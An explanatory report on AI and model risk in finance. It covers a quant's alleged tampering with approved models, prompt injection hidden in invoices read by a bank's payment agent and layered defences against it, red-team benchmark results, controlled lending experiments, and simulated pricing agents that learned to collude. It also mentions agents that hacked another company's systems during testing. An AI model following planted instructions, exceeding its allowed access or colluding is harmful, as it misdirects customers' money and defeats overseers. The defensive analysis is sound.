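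According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma employees had recognised weaknesses in some of its models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma had no written procedures to deal with the weaknesses and failed to supervise the employee.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) describes its later civil case against the employee, Jian Wu. The SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he altered at least 14 models so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, and that he presented them as original. Some clients lost at least $165 million as a result, which Two Sigma repaid.

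Copied forecasts do harm even if they are good. Suppose a fund gives equal weight to three models. If the third starts copying the first, the first model's forecasts determine two-thirds of the fund's trades instead of one-third. The fund takes larger bets than its managers intended, and its returns may look fine until the first model is wrong.

*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) adds that Wu allegedly made the changes after the firm had approved and released the models, and received about $23 million in pay for the year as a result. When the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly changed the settings again to hide it. When prosecutors announced the allegations in September 2025, no court had tested them and Wu was a fugitive. Bloomberg's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors*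 (2025) reports that he blamed the firm in a court filing, saying its controls were inadequate and linking them to a feud between its founders. His complaint about the controls is consistent with the SEC's findings, but it wouldn't excuse what he is accused of.

The missing control was a barrier between approving a model and changing it afterwards. A firm can build one with the same hashes that protect a document:

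1. When validators approve a model, the firm computes a hash of its code and settings and stores it where the model's developers cannot write.
2. Before each trading day, software computes the hash of the live version.
3. If the two differ and no second person has approved the change, the model does not trade.

This would not address prosecutors' other allegation, that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. If validators approve a bad model on misleading evidence, the hash only confirms that the model hasn't changed since. Validators need to choose the test data themselves. It also helps to monitor how models behave. If the correlation between two models' forecasts rises from 0.2 at approval to 0.95 six months later, the change needs an explanation even if the models' settings appear untouched.

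Approvals also depend on knowing who gave them. In a Cifas survey published in May 2026, 13% of employees said that in the past year they had either sold company login details to a former colleague or knew someone who had. Because logins can be sold, a password alone is weak proof that a second person approved a change.

### Ordinary fraud and adversarial examples

Reported crime mostly supports the view that financial firms should concentrate on forged payslips and stolen identities and leave adversarial examples to researchers. In an assessment, the City of London Police found that criminals increasingly use AI to support existing types of fraud, with cloned voices, manipulated images and fake websites. An ordinary lie is also easy and effective. The edited payslip cut the applicant's estimated chance of default from 14% to 6%, and she didn't need to know anything about the model. By contrast,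 the attacks Baviskar simulated required full access to the target model's parameters and reduced its ranking accuracy by about a tenth.

Crime figures can't show that adversarial examples are rare. Cifas has no category for them, and a firm that fell victim to one would probably file it as a false application or never notice. Attackers also don't always need full access to the model, since they can experiment on an imitation of it. The danger varies between systems. A loan applicant gets a few attempts and has to state facts that an employer can confirm, while somebody testing stolen cards can make thousands of small payments and see immediately which ones the model allows.

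Confirming incomes and employment at the source is still the lender's best use of money, because it works against both problems. But a simple comparison with the employer's figure would let through the applicant who claims 24 months in her job instead of 23, because the difference is within the lender's 10% tolerance. The lender should therefore use the employer's figure in the model instead of hers.

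This remedy fails when a model reads the document directly and the altered part contains no fact to check. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) shows that a small pattern printed in the corner of an invoice can make a document-reading model return an answer the attacker chose. An invoice can also carry a prompt injection. A firm whose software pays invoices based on a model's reading should compare the amount and account number with its own purchase records before each payment.

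## What changes when the system is a language model that reads untrusted text?

In prompt injection, someone plants text so that a language model treats it as an instruction. This can change what an agent does next, including which account it pays, whereas a forged payslip changes one number that goes into a credit model. Firms can filter out some planted text, but they also need limits on the agent's actions that still apply when the filter misses it.

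### Why the model can't separate data from instructions

Most software keeps commands apart from data. When a bank's website looks up a customer called Smith, the program sends the database a fixed command and sends the name separately. A properly written program never treats the text in the name field as a command, whatever the customer types there.

A language model has no such separation. The software joins the bank's instructions, the customer's request and any documents into one sequence, and the model calculates a likely continuation from all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the bank's instructions priority. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but nothing in the software enforces the priority. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, warned that firms may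 never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can the comparable attack on databases.

The problem is harder because legitimate documents also contain text that is both data and an instruction. For example, suppliers routinely write "please pay within 30 days to the account below" on their invoices. The agent should act on this if the customer owes the money and ignore it if she doesn't, but it can't tell which is true from the wording alone.

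Any text from outside can therefore be used to tamper with the system. An applicant could plant a sentence in her loan file asking the model to describe her income as verified. A fraudster could plant instructions in an email to customer service, or on a web page that an AI agent reads while researching a company's shares. Zeng and colleagues describe versions that use invisible characters, which a clerk reading the same file may not notice.

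The harm an attacker can do depends on the agent's tools. If a model only summarises emails, an attacker can make it write a false summary. The agents that Fintech News Singapore describes can initiate payments, submit trading orders and approve credit applications.

### One payment request

Suppose a bank offers small businesses an agent that reads and pays their invoices. A café owner asks it to pay this month's suppliers. One invoice in her inbox is from a fraudster posing as her coffee supplier, whom she owes $1,840. It contains hidden instructions for the agent to pay $4,800 into the fraudster's account. The bank's filter, a second model trained to recognise planted instructions, scans the email but misses the attack.

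The bank treats the owner's request as trusted, because she logged in to make it, and everything in her inbox as untrusted. It uses two models to keep them apart. A planning model sees only her request. A reading model sees the invoices but has no tools, so it can't pay anyone. Labelling an invoice as untrusted and giving it to a single model would protect her less, because that model could still follow instructions hidden in it.

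The reading model may return only typed fields, which have fixed formats: a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount, a currency and an account number. Software rejects anything else. The planted sentence can't reach the planning model because no field accepts sentences. But the reading model can still fill in false values. Here it returns $4,800 and the fraudster's account number, both in the right format.

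Next, the payment software compares these fields with records that an email's sender can't alter. The café's order system shows $1,840 owed, but the account number doesn't match the one the owner confirmed with her supplier by phone last year, so the payment stops. If the café had no order on file, as with an emergency plumber, the software would have nothing to compare the fields with. The records need protection too, because if the agent could update a supplier's account number based on an email, the fraudster could change the record first and send his invoice a week later.

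Even if an attacker gets the false invoice through, the agent has only the tools this job requires. It can propose payments from the café's account, but it can't add a payee, raise a limit or open another customer's account. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, also recommends keeping login details away from agents and having a separate service authenticate and carry out transactions. That way, an attacker who controls the agent can't steal a password from it.

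Restricting tools doesn't stop this attack, because paying invoices requires the payment tool. The same problem arose in *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The tools needed for the legitimate task were enough to carry out the attack in 17% of its attack cases.

The payment service also requires a mandate signed by the owner. When she set up the agent, she used a key stored on her phone to sign one that allows payments of up to $2,000 each to listed suppliers until 31 December. The service checks the signature and refuses to pay $4,800, whatever the agent requests. The agent doesn't hold the key, so it can't sign a wider mandate. The signature proves that she agreed to those limits, but it doesn't prove that an invoice is genuine, so a fraudster who had altered the supplier's record could still get $1,990.

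An agent's authority is harder for a bank to check when the customer supplies the agent. Chia Der Jiun, managing director of MAS, said on 19 November 2026 that a bank doesn't know whether such an agent is acting within the customer's instructions, according to Head Topics' *MAS warns against sharing bank login details with AI agents*. He advised consumers not to give agents their bank logins and asked who would bear the loss if an agent exceeded its instructions. MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would give the bank the agent's identity, the customer it represents and the limits of its mandate.

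Finally, the owner must confirm any payment that takes the day's total above $1,000. A message on her phone shows the amount and payee, which the bank takes from the payment order because the fraudster may have influenced any summary the agent writes. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of that approval because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too readily. An owner who has approved 200 correct payments may approve the next one without reading it. If a bank's own staff approve payments, the bank can measure this bias by slipping test payments with obvious errors into their queue.

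### Which safeguards work when nobody notices the attack

| Safeguard | Does somebody or something have to notice a problem? | What it still prevents if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for planted text | Yes | Nothing |
| Separate models and typed fields | No | Planted sentences reaching the planning model, though not false values |
| Comparison with independent records | Yes, the values must differ from the record | Nothing |
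| Restricted tools | No | Actions outside the agent's list |
| Signed mandate | No | Payments above the signed amount, to unlisted payees or after the end date |
| Confirmation by a person | Yes | Nothing, if the person approves out of habit |
| Daily cap | No | Losses above the cap on that account that day |

Suppose the bank caps what the agent can pay from each account at $5,000 a day. Even if the filter and every other safeguard fail, the café can lose at most $5,000 through the agent that day, because the cap doesn't depend on them. But the payment system has to enforce the cap outside the model, count pending payments and process requests one at a time. Otherwise, two payments of $3,000 sent at the same moment might both be approved, because each is checked against a running total of zero.

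The cap doesn't limit losses over a longer period or across accounts. An attack that nobody noticed could take $150,000 from one account in 30 days. If the fraudster sends his invoice to 2,000 customers, he can take up to 2,000 × $5,000, or $10 million, in a day. A filter that catches 99% of attacks would reduce this to about 20 accounts and $100,000 if attacks succeeded or failed independently. But the bank uses the same models and filter for everybody, so text that works on one account will probably work on many others, and the loss could be far closer to $10 million.

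The bank therefore needs another limit on the total. Suppose its customers' agents normally pay $60,000 a day to accounts that the bank first saw within the past week. A bank-wide limit of $100,000 a day on such payments would cap the day's losses to new accounts. The fraudster could get around it by using an older account. He could also use up the allowance on purpose, which would block honest payments until staff stepped in.

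Limits also help when an agent exceeds its authority with no attacker involved. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into another company's systems during testing, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*. A payment cap can contain such an agent only if it can't reach the software that enforces the cap.

### Test results and real losses

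*FinVault* (2026) tested agents in 31 simulated financial workflows based on regulatory cases, with databases that the agents could change. Its 963 test cases include prompt injections, other attempts to get around a model's rules, and harmless requests. On average, attacks succeeded 50% of the time against the most vulnerable model and 6.7% against the most resistant. Even 6.7% is high for a system that makes payments, because a fraudster who sent 20 invoices would have a 75% chance of at least one success if each attempt were independent. The researchers chose the attacks and built the workflows, so these rates don't show how often criminals would succeed at a real bank.

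A low success rate can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. *AgentDojo* pairs 16 tasks in a simulated bank account, such as paying a bill, with nine goals an attacker might have. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute used *AgentDojo* to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the testers' strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. These results weren't specific to banking. Anthropic has also released several generations of models since then, so current models may do much better. A bank that tests its agent only against published attacks could still greatly underestimate how often an attack would succeed.

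Filters have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Zeng and colleagues add that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks, and that attacks on agents develop faster than peer review.

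Well-documented losses are scarce, and one of the clearest comes from a game. In November 2024, the makers of an agent called Freysa gave it control of a pool of cryptocurrency, instructed it never to release the money, and charged people to try to persuade it to do so. After 481 failed attempts, a player succeeded and received about $47,000. This differs from an attack hidden in a document, because the player wrote to the agent directly and the makers had invited the attempts. But the model's judgement was the only control over the payment, and it eventually failed. As with adversarial examples, banks may be recording similar losses as ordinary fraud.

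### Reconstructing what the agent did

If the fraudulent payment goes through, the bank has to find out why. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* describes an agent as a combination of a language model, instructions, tools, memory and guardrails, and treats the whole sequence of steps as the thing to examine. A record of the payment and the model's version would therefore leave out most of what matters. The bank should store:

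- the owner's request and her signed mandate;
- the exact file that the reading model received, including any text invisible on screen, and its hash;
- the versions of both models, their instructions, the filter and the tools, along with anything in the agent's memory;
- the fields that the reading model returned;
- every request to a tool and the result;
- the outcome of each check, with the limit and the running total at that moment;
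- what the confirmation message showed, who approved it and how long they took.

The bank needs the models' actual outputs because running the same input again can produce a different answer. Asking the agent afterwards why it paid is no substitute, because its explanation is newly generated text that may sound convincing without describing the real cause.

With these records, staff can see that the reading model returned $4,800 from an invoice whose visible text showed $1,840. They can then search for the file's hash in other customers' records and freeze payments based on that file. If the fraudster varied each file slightly, the hashes will differ, and staff will have to search for the fraudster's account number instead.

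The logs also create risks. They contain customers' financial details, so the bank has to restrict who can read them, and the agent must not be able to change them. They also contain the planted text, so if the bank uses another language model to summarise them, the hidden instruction may mislead that model too.

### Singapore's guidance on guardrails

SR 26-2, the American guidance on model risk, excludes generative AI, but two publications issued for Singapore's financial sector in March 2026 cover it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a toolkit on 20 March, and the banking association published a handbook on 24 March (Rajah & Tann, *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*). The toolkit, developed with financial firms, covers traditional, generative and agentic AI. It contains 17 broad, non-binding recommendations, with practical steps for each (Hogan Lovells,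 *From principles to practice*).

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which has May 2025 on its cover, goes into more detail on generative AI. It draws on more than 30 uses at member banks and sets out nine kinds of guardrail:

- governance and staff training;
- filters on inputs and outputs;
- changes to the model itself;
- red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system;
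- careful design of the instructions given to the model;
- monitoring and validation;
- human review;
- feedback from users;
- telling users when they are dealing with AI.

The association advises banks to match human review to the risk. A tool that directs customers to the right form may need only periodic checks, while one that approves reimbursements may need comprehensive human monitoring. Banks should pair monitoring with a contingency plan, such as switching to a manual process, a backup model or an older version. The association also advises them to abandon any use of generative AI that they lack the resources to run responsibly.

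The handbook is less helpful for the café's bank. It leaves cybersecurity to other committees of the association and doesn't include prompt injection among its 14 risks, though it does list the technique for use in red teaming. The input filter it recommends screens users' prompts, but the café owner's prompt was honest and the attack was in the invoice. MAS had named prompt injection as a risk in its draft guidelines of November 2025, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025).

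The association also allows lighter controls for simple, low-risk internal uses. Similarly, *FinLLM Safety Report Part III*, from Aveni Labs, a company that develops language models for finance, describes full input and output filtering for public-facing applications and a more efficient set-up for internal tools. Lighter controls make sense for software that proofreads staff memos. But an internal tool that reads customers' emails takes in untrusted text, so a bank should also consider who wrote the text and what the tool can do with it.

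The Association of Banks in Singapore has since published a companion guide on validating guardrails, according to its *AI & Data Management*. The guide is important because a bank can install all nine kinds of guardrail without knowing whether any of them works.

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Its checkpoints verify and record each action an AI agent proposes before the action takes place. The checks cover whether the agent is registered and which controls apply to the action, according to The Business Times. Firms have tried the approach in payments, treasury operations, wealth management and compliance reviews, as Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports. A checkpoint can stop a bad payment without establishing why the model proposed it. However, SAFR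 creates no obligation, as it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

### The cost in usefulness and delay

Separating planning from reading makes an agent somewhat less capable. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a system that works much like the bank's two models. With its security guarantees in place, it completed 77% of the *AgentDojo* tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and processed almost three times as much text. For payments, that seems a reasonable trade-off. A detector tested in the original *AgentDojo* study had a worse one. It cut successful attacks to 8%, but rejected so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

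Typed fields also discard useful information. If the coffee supplier adds a note that half the order will arrive late, no field can hold it, and the agent pays in full. The agent can't pay the emergency plumber until the owner adds him to the list of approved suppliers.

Confirming payments takes customers' time. Suppose 2,000 businesses each make three payments a day through the agent, and confirming one takes a minute. Confirming all 6,000 would take 100 hours a day. If only 10% of payments push an account's daily total above the $1,000 threshold, confirming just those would take 10 hours. In return, the bank accepts that up to $1,000 a day could leave each account without confirmation, or $2 million across all of them. For payments to new accounts, the bank-wide limit reduces that total to $100,000.

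Chia said SAFR's first phase had shown that agents need enough autonomy to do useful work within clear boundaries, with stronger controls where they have more discretion or impact. The delay a firm can accept also depends on the task. Suppliers often allow 30 days for payment, so the bank can hold the first payment to a new account for 24 hours with little inconvenience to the café, leaving time to cancel a fraudulent one. A trading agent that waited even a minute for approval might miss its target price, so its owner would have to rely more on small position limits and on keeping untrusted text away from the agent.

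The bank may not need a language model for some payments. If the coffee supplier sends its invoices in a fixed electronic format, ordinary software can read the amount and account number, and hidden sentences won't affect it. The bank would still have to check those numbers against the café's records.

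## What happens when a live system experiments on real customers or markets?

A lender only sees whether people repay the loans it makes, so it can't tell when it has wrongly declined someone. This is known as the selective labels problem. One remedy is exploration, such as approving a few applicants the lender would normally refuse. This can correct errors that monitoring alone would miss, but some customers end up with loans they can't repay. In financial markets, another concern is that systems that learn by trial and error may learn to avoid competing with each other, as they have in simulations.

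### How a wrong refusal sustains itself

Suppose the lender has made loans to 50 delivery drivers, whose true default rate is 6%. It should expect three defaults but, through bad luck, gets seven. The chance of seven or more is about 3%. The next version of the model puts the drivers' risk at 14%, above the 10% cut-off, so the lender stops lending to drivers and gets no new repayment data that could correct the estimate.

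If only one of the 50 drivers had defaulted, the lender would have been too optimistic, but it would have kept lending to drivers and seen their default rate rise towards 6%. Selective labels therefore let a lender correct its optimistic errors but not its pessimistic ones. Out of 100 groups like the drivers, about three would have luck as bad as theirs.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model of lending. If a lender only approves people above its current threshold, that threshold can end up too high, and the paper warns that the lender will then approve too few people from minority groups. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that applicants may change their behaviour in response to each new model. The lender then retrains on people who have already adapted to its previous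 model, and still sees outcomes only for those it approved.

### What a lender can infer without new loans

Declined applicants can far outnumber borrowers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications to LendingClub from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans and 8,644 of those defaulted. The default rate among borrowers was 16%. The rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if every declined applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have, and the data alone can't narrow that range. LendingClub also recorded the two groups differently. For example, the loan amount for declined applicants was the full amount they had requested, while for borrowers it could be an amount the credit department had reduced.

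Lenders often fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes from those of similar borrowers. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that give some borrowers extra weight or extrapolate from them. For instance, if borrowers who scored just under 10% defaulted 9% of the time, the lender might assume that applicants who scored just over 10% would default slightly more often. This works only if the two groups don't differ in some important way that the lender hasn't recorded. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites research by Crook and Banasik, which found that such assumptions hold only under narrow conditions.

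In one example, a German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reproduced an earlier reject-inference analysis of the bank's records, which the paper's author had co-written, and concluded that the data could not identify what the method was supposed to correct. It also cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when a lender keeps retraining its model, reject inference can raise the model's overall accuracy while its recall (the share of relevant cases it catches) collapses.

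If a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random and one officer approves more than another, the lender can learn from the extra loans how borderline applicants repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tested methods based on this idea on 10,459 approved home loans, after hiding some of the outcomes. But a lender that replaces 20 officers with one model loses this variation between officers, and has to create some deliberately to keep learning.

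### Three ways to explore

The simplest method is to approve a small random share of the applicants a lender would normally decline. Suppose the lender approves 1% of 4,000 such applicants each month, or 40 people. If 30% of them default and each default costs 60% of a $5,000 loan, or $3,000, the expected credit loss is 40 × 0.30 × $3,000 = $36,000 a month. If the other 28 each pay about $400 in interest, the net cost falls to about $25,000.

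After a year the lender has made 480 of these loans. If 144 default, it can estimate the default rate among declined applicants at 30%, give or take about 4 percentage points. It won't know whether the last of these loans defaulted until the end of the second year.

An overall rate doesn't help the delivery drivers, though. If the lender declines 100 drivers a month, it will approve only about one a month under this scheme, or 12 a year, which is too few to show that their true rate is 6%. Much of the scheme's money also goes to people who almost certainly won't repay.

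Thompson sampling directs more of the exploration to cases where the lender is unsure. For each applicant, the software:

1. works out which default rates are plausible for the applicant's group, given past results;
2. draws one of those rates at random, with likelier rates coming up more often;
3. approves the applicant if the drawn rate is below 10%;
4. updates the plausible rates when the outcome arrives.

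If seven of 50 drivers defaulted and the lender knows nothing else about them, about 13% of the draws fall below 10%, so the lender would approve about 13 of the 100 drivers each month. If 200 more drivers get loans and 12 of them default, about 88% of later draws will fall below 10%, and the lender will approve most drivers. In a group with repeated missed payments, where 150 of 500 past borrowers defaulted, almost no draw would fall below 10%, so the lender would approve almost nobody.

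The upper confidence bound method calculates the best result that the data still make plausible for each uncertain choice, then acts as if that result were true. The drivers' observed default rate of 14% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a rate two standard errors lower, about 4%, is still plausible. That is below the cut-off, so the lender approves every driver. For the group with missed payments, the lowest plausible rate is about 26%, which is above the cut-off, so the lender declines them all. If the drivers' true default rate were 14%, the method would stop approving them after the outcomes of about 300 loans.

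Label delay makes this method dangerous for a lender. It would approve all 100 drivers each month and lend a total of $6 million to 1,200 drivers before the first month's defaults were known. Thompson sampling would lend about $780,000 over the same period. Both methods suit choices with quick results, such as which version of a web page to show.

A lender that uses software to set interest rates finds out within a day whether a customer has accepted a 15% rate, but not for a year whether she can pay it. If the software learns only from acceptances, it may set high rates that attract people nobody else will lend to.

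### Limits on what the system may try

The lender can refuse to experiment with some applicants, such as those whose income can't cover the payments or whose payslip has failed a check, however much it might learn from them. The method in the 2025 paper on bounded exploration also limits how far below the normal threshold a lender may go and how often. For example, the lender might explore only with applicants whose scores are between 10% and 20%.

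A cap on exposure limits the damage if the lender's assumptions are wrong. If the lender makes 40 loans of $5,000 each month, it can't lose more than $2.4 million of principal in a year, even if every borrower defaults. Capping experimental loans at $1,000 would cut the expected credit loss to $7,200 a month, but the lender would then learn how people repay $1,000, which may be a poor guide to how they repay $5,000.

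A stopping rule based on defaults would trigger too late, because the lender would have made almost all 480 loans before it had the first month's results. The lender should run a sequential test on early arrears instead.

Researchers have also developed a rule that limits the cost of exploration at every step. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) requires that at any time t

reward earned so far ≥ (1 − α) × reward the existing method would have earned so far

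where α is the share the firm is willing to give up. In the paper's example, a company testing new versions of its website sets α at 0.1, so it accepts losing at most 10% of the revenue from its usual site. ("Bandit" is the usual name for problems in which a system must choose repeatedly between actions with uncertain rewards, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.) *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same rule when each case has its own features and the company's current strategy is the baseline, which is closer to the lender's situation.

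The exploration budget is the difference between the two sides of the rule. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $400 and a default costs it $3,000. The lender's ordinary loans earn 5,700 × $400 − 300 × $3,000 = $1.38 million a month, or $230 per loan. If α is 0.02, each ordinary loan adds 2% of $230, or $4.60, to the budget. The lender must make about 650 ordinary loans, just over three days' worth, before the budget can cover one default on an experimental loan.

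The number of experiments the rule allows depends on whether it counts expected or actual losses. At α = 0.02, the lender can lose up to $27,600 a month on experiments. An experimental loan loses $620 on average, so a rule based on expected losses would allow about 44 a month. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the rule to the rewards actually received. The lender won't know those rewards for a year, so the safe approach is to count every open experimental loan as a $3,000 loss, which would allow nine a month. To make 40 experimental loans a month, the lender would have to raise α to about 0.087.

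*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) suggests checking the loss limit at intervals instead of at every step, which allows more exploration but also lets losses temporarily exceed the limit. A stricter version in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every choice to earn at least (1 − α) of what the baseline choice would have earned. For a lender, that would prevent almost any useful exploration. When the baseline choice is to refuse an applicant, it earns nothing, so the lender could not make the loan if it expected a loss.

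All versions of this rule protect the firm's total reward. The 12 borrowers who default each month barely affect a total of $1.38 million, so the lender needs separate limits to protect those borrowers.

### Recording the probability of each decision

If a system chooses at random, the lender must record the probability of each choice when the system makes it. The lender needs these probabilities for off-policy evaluation, which means using the results to judge a different policy.

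The inverse-propensity estimator gives more weight to decisions that were unlikely:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ (r × q / p)

Here n is the number of cases, r is the result of the action taken, p is the logged probability of that action, and q is its probability under the policy the lender wants to evaluate. Suppose the lender wants to know what would happen if it approved all 4,000 declined applicants, so q is 1. It gave each of them a 0.01 probability of approval and approved 40. Each approved applicant has a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100 and so represents 100 applicants. If 12 of the 40 default, the estimated default rate is 12 × 100 / 4,000 = 30%. One more default would raise it to 32.5%. If the probability were 0.001, the lender would make about four loans, and a single default would move the estimate by 25 percentage points.

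The weights matter most when probabilities vary. Suppose the lender explores more among applicants with lower scores:

| Estimated risk | Declined applicants | Probability of approval | Loans | Weight | Defaults | Defaults × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 2,000 | 0.015 | 30 | 66.7 | 6 | 400 |
| Above 20% | 2,000 | 0.005 | 10 | 200 | 4 | 800 |

Ten of the 40 borrowers defaulted, so a simple average gives 25%. The weighted estimate is 1,200 / 4,000 = 30%, which corrects for the lender giving fewer loans to the riskier half. With Thompson sampling, the approval probabilities change after every update, so the lender has to record them as it goes. The upper confidence bound method approves either everyone or nobody in a group at a given time, so when it rejects a group, there are no loan results to weight.

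A firm can try to estimate missing probabilities from its ordinary records, but the result may be badly wrong. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JUBILEE* by simulating debt collection. Each simulated world contained a million loans. The collector could do nothing, send a message, phone or visit, and could offer discounts of up to 55%. In some worlds, the collector contacted the harder cases more often because of facts missing from the records.

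In those simulated worlds, estimates from the ordinary records undervalued a policy of visiting borrowers by about a fifth. Visits looked ineffective because the collector had used them on people who were less likely to pay. Several estimation methods gave similar results, all of them wrong. Estimates based only on decisions marked as random did not show this error, but their margins of error were about three times as wide. The simulation randomised about 59,000 decisions per run, of which fewer than 1,500 matched the policy under test. Randomising 8% of decisions lowered the collector's score by about 0.5%.

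Prado and colleagues did not calibrate the simulation to real loans, so the error may be larger or smaller at an actual firm. They also found that the visiting policy ranked last by their main score but first by cash collected before subtracting the cost of the visits, so a firm with good records could still choose the wrong policy if it measured the wrong result.

### Releasing a new model in stages

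A lender can learn a good deal about a new model before it affects anybody. In shadow running, the new model scores live applications while the old one makes the decisions. Suppose that, out of 10,000 applications, the new model would approve 300 that the old one declines and decline 300 that the old one approves. Staff can check for wrong units, missing data or an odd approval rate, and after a year they can see how the 300 applicants that only the old model approved have repaid. They can't see how the 300 that only the new model approved would have repaid, because the old model declined them.

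In a limited release, the new model decides a small share of cases, perhaps 5% at first and then 25%. This limits the damage from obvious faults. The mistyped cut-off in the first section added about $670,000 of loans a day, but at 5% of applications it would have added about $33,000. A first week without problems doesn't rule out rare faults, though.

An A/B test assigns customers at random to the old or new model and compares the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 5% to 4%, the lender needs about 6,700 loans from each model. Making those loans takes a little over two months, and the lender must then wait a year for the outcomes.

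The default rate alone is also a poor basis for choosing between the models. A model that approves only the safest half of applicants will have fewer defaults, but it may earn less and turn away many good borrowers. The lender should compare total profit, approvals and hardship across everyone assigned to each model. It should also assign each person to one model permanently. Otherwise, an applicant declined by one model could keep reapplying until she gets the other.

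### Are experiments fair to borrowers?

The lender's experiment has a net cost of $25,000 a month, or about $4 for each ordinary borrower if the lender passes the cost on. The 144 people who default over the year are harmed far more. They may face debt collectors, and in the United States a default can stay on a credit report for seven years. The experiment mostly benefits future applicants.

Supporters of exploration can reply that refusing people also does harm, though nobody records it. Suppose the experiment shows that 400 of the 4,000 people declined each month default only 8% of the time. The lender can then approve them, and 368 more people a month will get loans and repay them. That is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't show that the 144 were treated fairly. They asked for the loans, but they probably took approval to mean that the lender expected them to repay. The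 lender should tell participants that the loan falls outside its usual criteria and let them turn it down, even if this slightly changes who takes part.

Loans can benefit borrowers on average even when the risk of default is high. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) studied a South African lender that randomly approved some applicants it had narrowly rejected. The loans cost about 200% a year, but 6 to 12 months later the applicants assigned to approval were more likely to have a job and less likely to report hunger than the others. The study covered only borderline applicants in one country, so it provides little evidence about people far above the cut-off. Borrowers who default may also be seriously harmed even if the average effect is positive.

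This evidence supports a narrower experiment. If the lender made its 40 exploratory loans a month only to applicants with scores from 10% to 20%, and a fifth of them defaulted, it would have eight defaults instead of 12, and its credit loss would fall from $36,000 to $24,000. The lender would learn nothing about applicants above 20%, but they are the most likely to default.

The law may require such limits. From 20 November 2026, a European directive on consumer credit allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. A lender would find it hard to defend a loan approved at random for somebody whose income can't cover the payments. American law has ability-to-repay rules for mortgages and credit cards, but no equivalent general rule for personal loans.

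The lender in this experiment can still meet its duty to give declined applicants specific reasons, because its random decisions only turn refusals into approvals. The other 3,960 applicants are declined because of their debts or missed payments, as they would have been without the experiment, and their letters can truthfully say so. This becomes harder to defend as the share of random approvals rises. If half of the applicants who would have been declined got loans by lottery, losing the lottery would be a main reason for refusing the other half.

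Randomly refusing people who would normally be approved is much harder to justify. The true reason for the refusal would be a random number, and the lender would lose the chance to see whether the applicant repaid, so it should exclude random refusals from its experiments. Experiments with interest rates raise a similar objection. On a $5,000 loan repaid over a year, a customer randomly charged 15% instead of 9% pays about $168 more and gets nothing for it. The lender could instead test discounts from its standard rate, so that nobody pays more because of the experiment.

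A lottery among declined applicants gives each of them the same chance of a loan, but it doesn't spread the risks equally over the population. If the lender declines one group more often, that group gets more of the experimental loans and more of the resulting defaults. The lender should track these loans and defaults by group, especially if it uses a method such as Thompson sampling that gives some groups more loans than others.

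### Trading agents that learn not to compete

*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* points out that a trading system can still track an asset's price after deciding not to buy it. But the system can't measure how its own order would have moved the price or how other traders would have responded. An A/B test may not reveal this either, because both versions of the system trade in the same market and affect each other's results.

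Some researchers worry that agents learning by trial and error will come to compete less because they all earn more that way. The best-known simulation, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), had software agents set prices for competing firms using Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table that estimates the value of each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, then moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the result. Leaving aside future rewards, if new results have a weight of 10% and an action valued at 100 earns 80, its value falls to 98.

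The agents settled on prices well above the competitive level but somewhat below the monopoly price. They could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. With three or four firms, collusion was weaker but still substantial.

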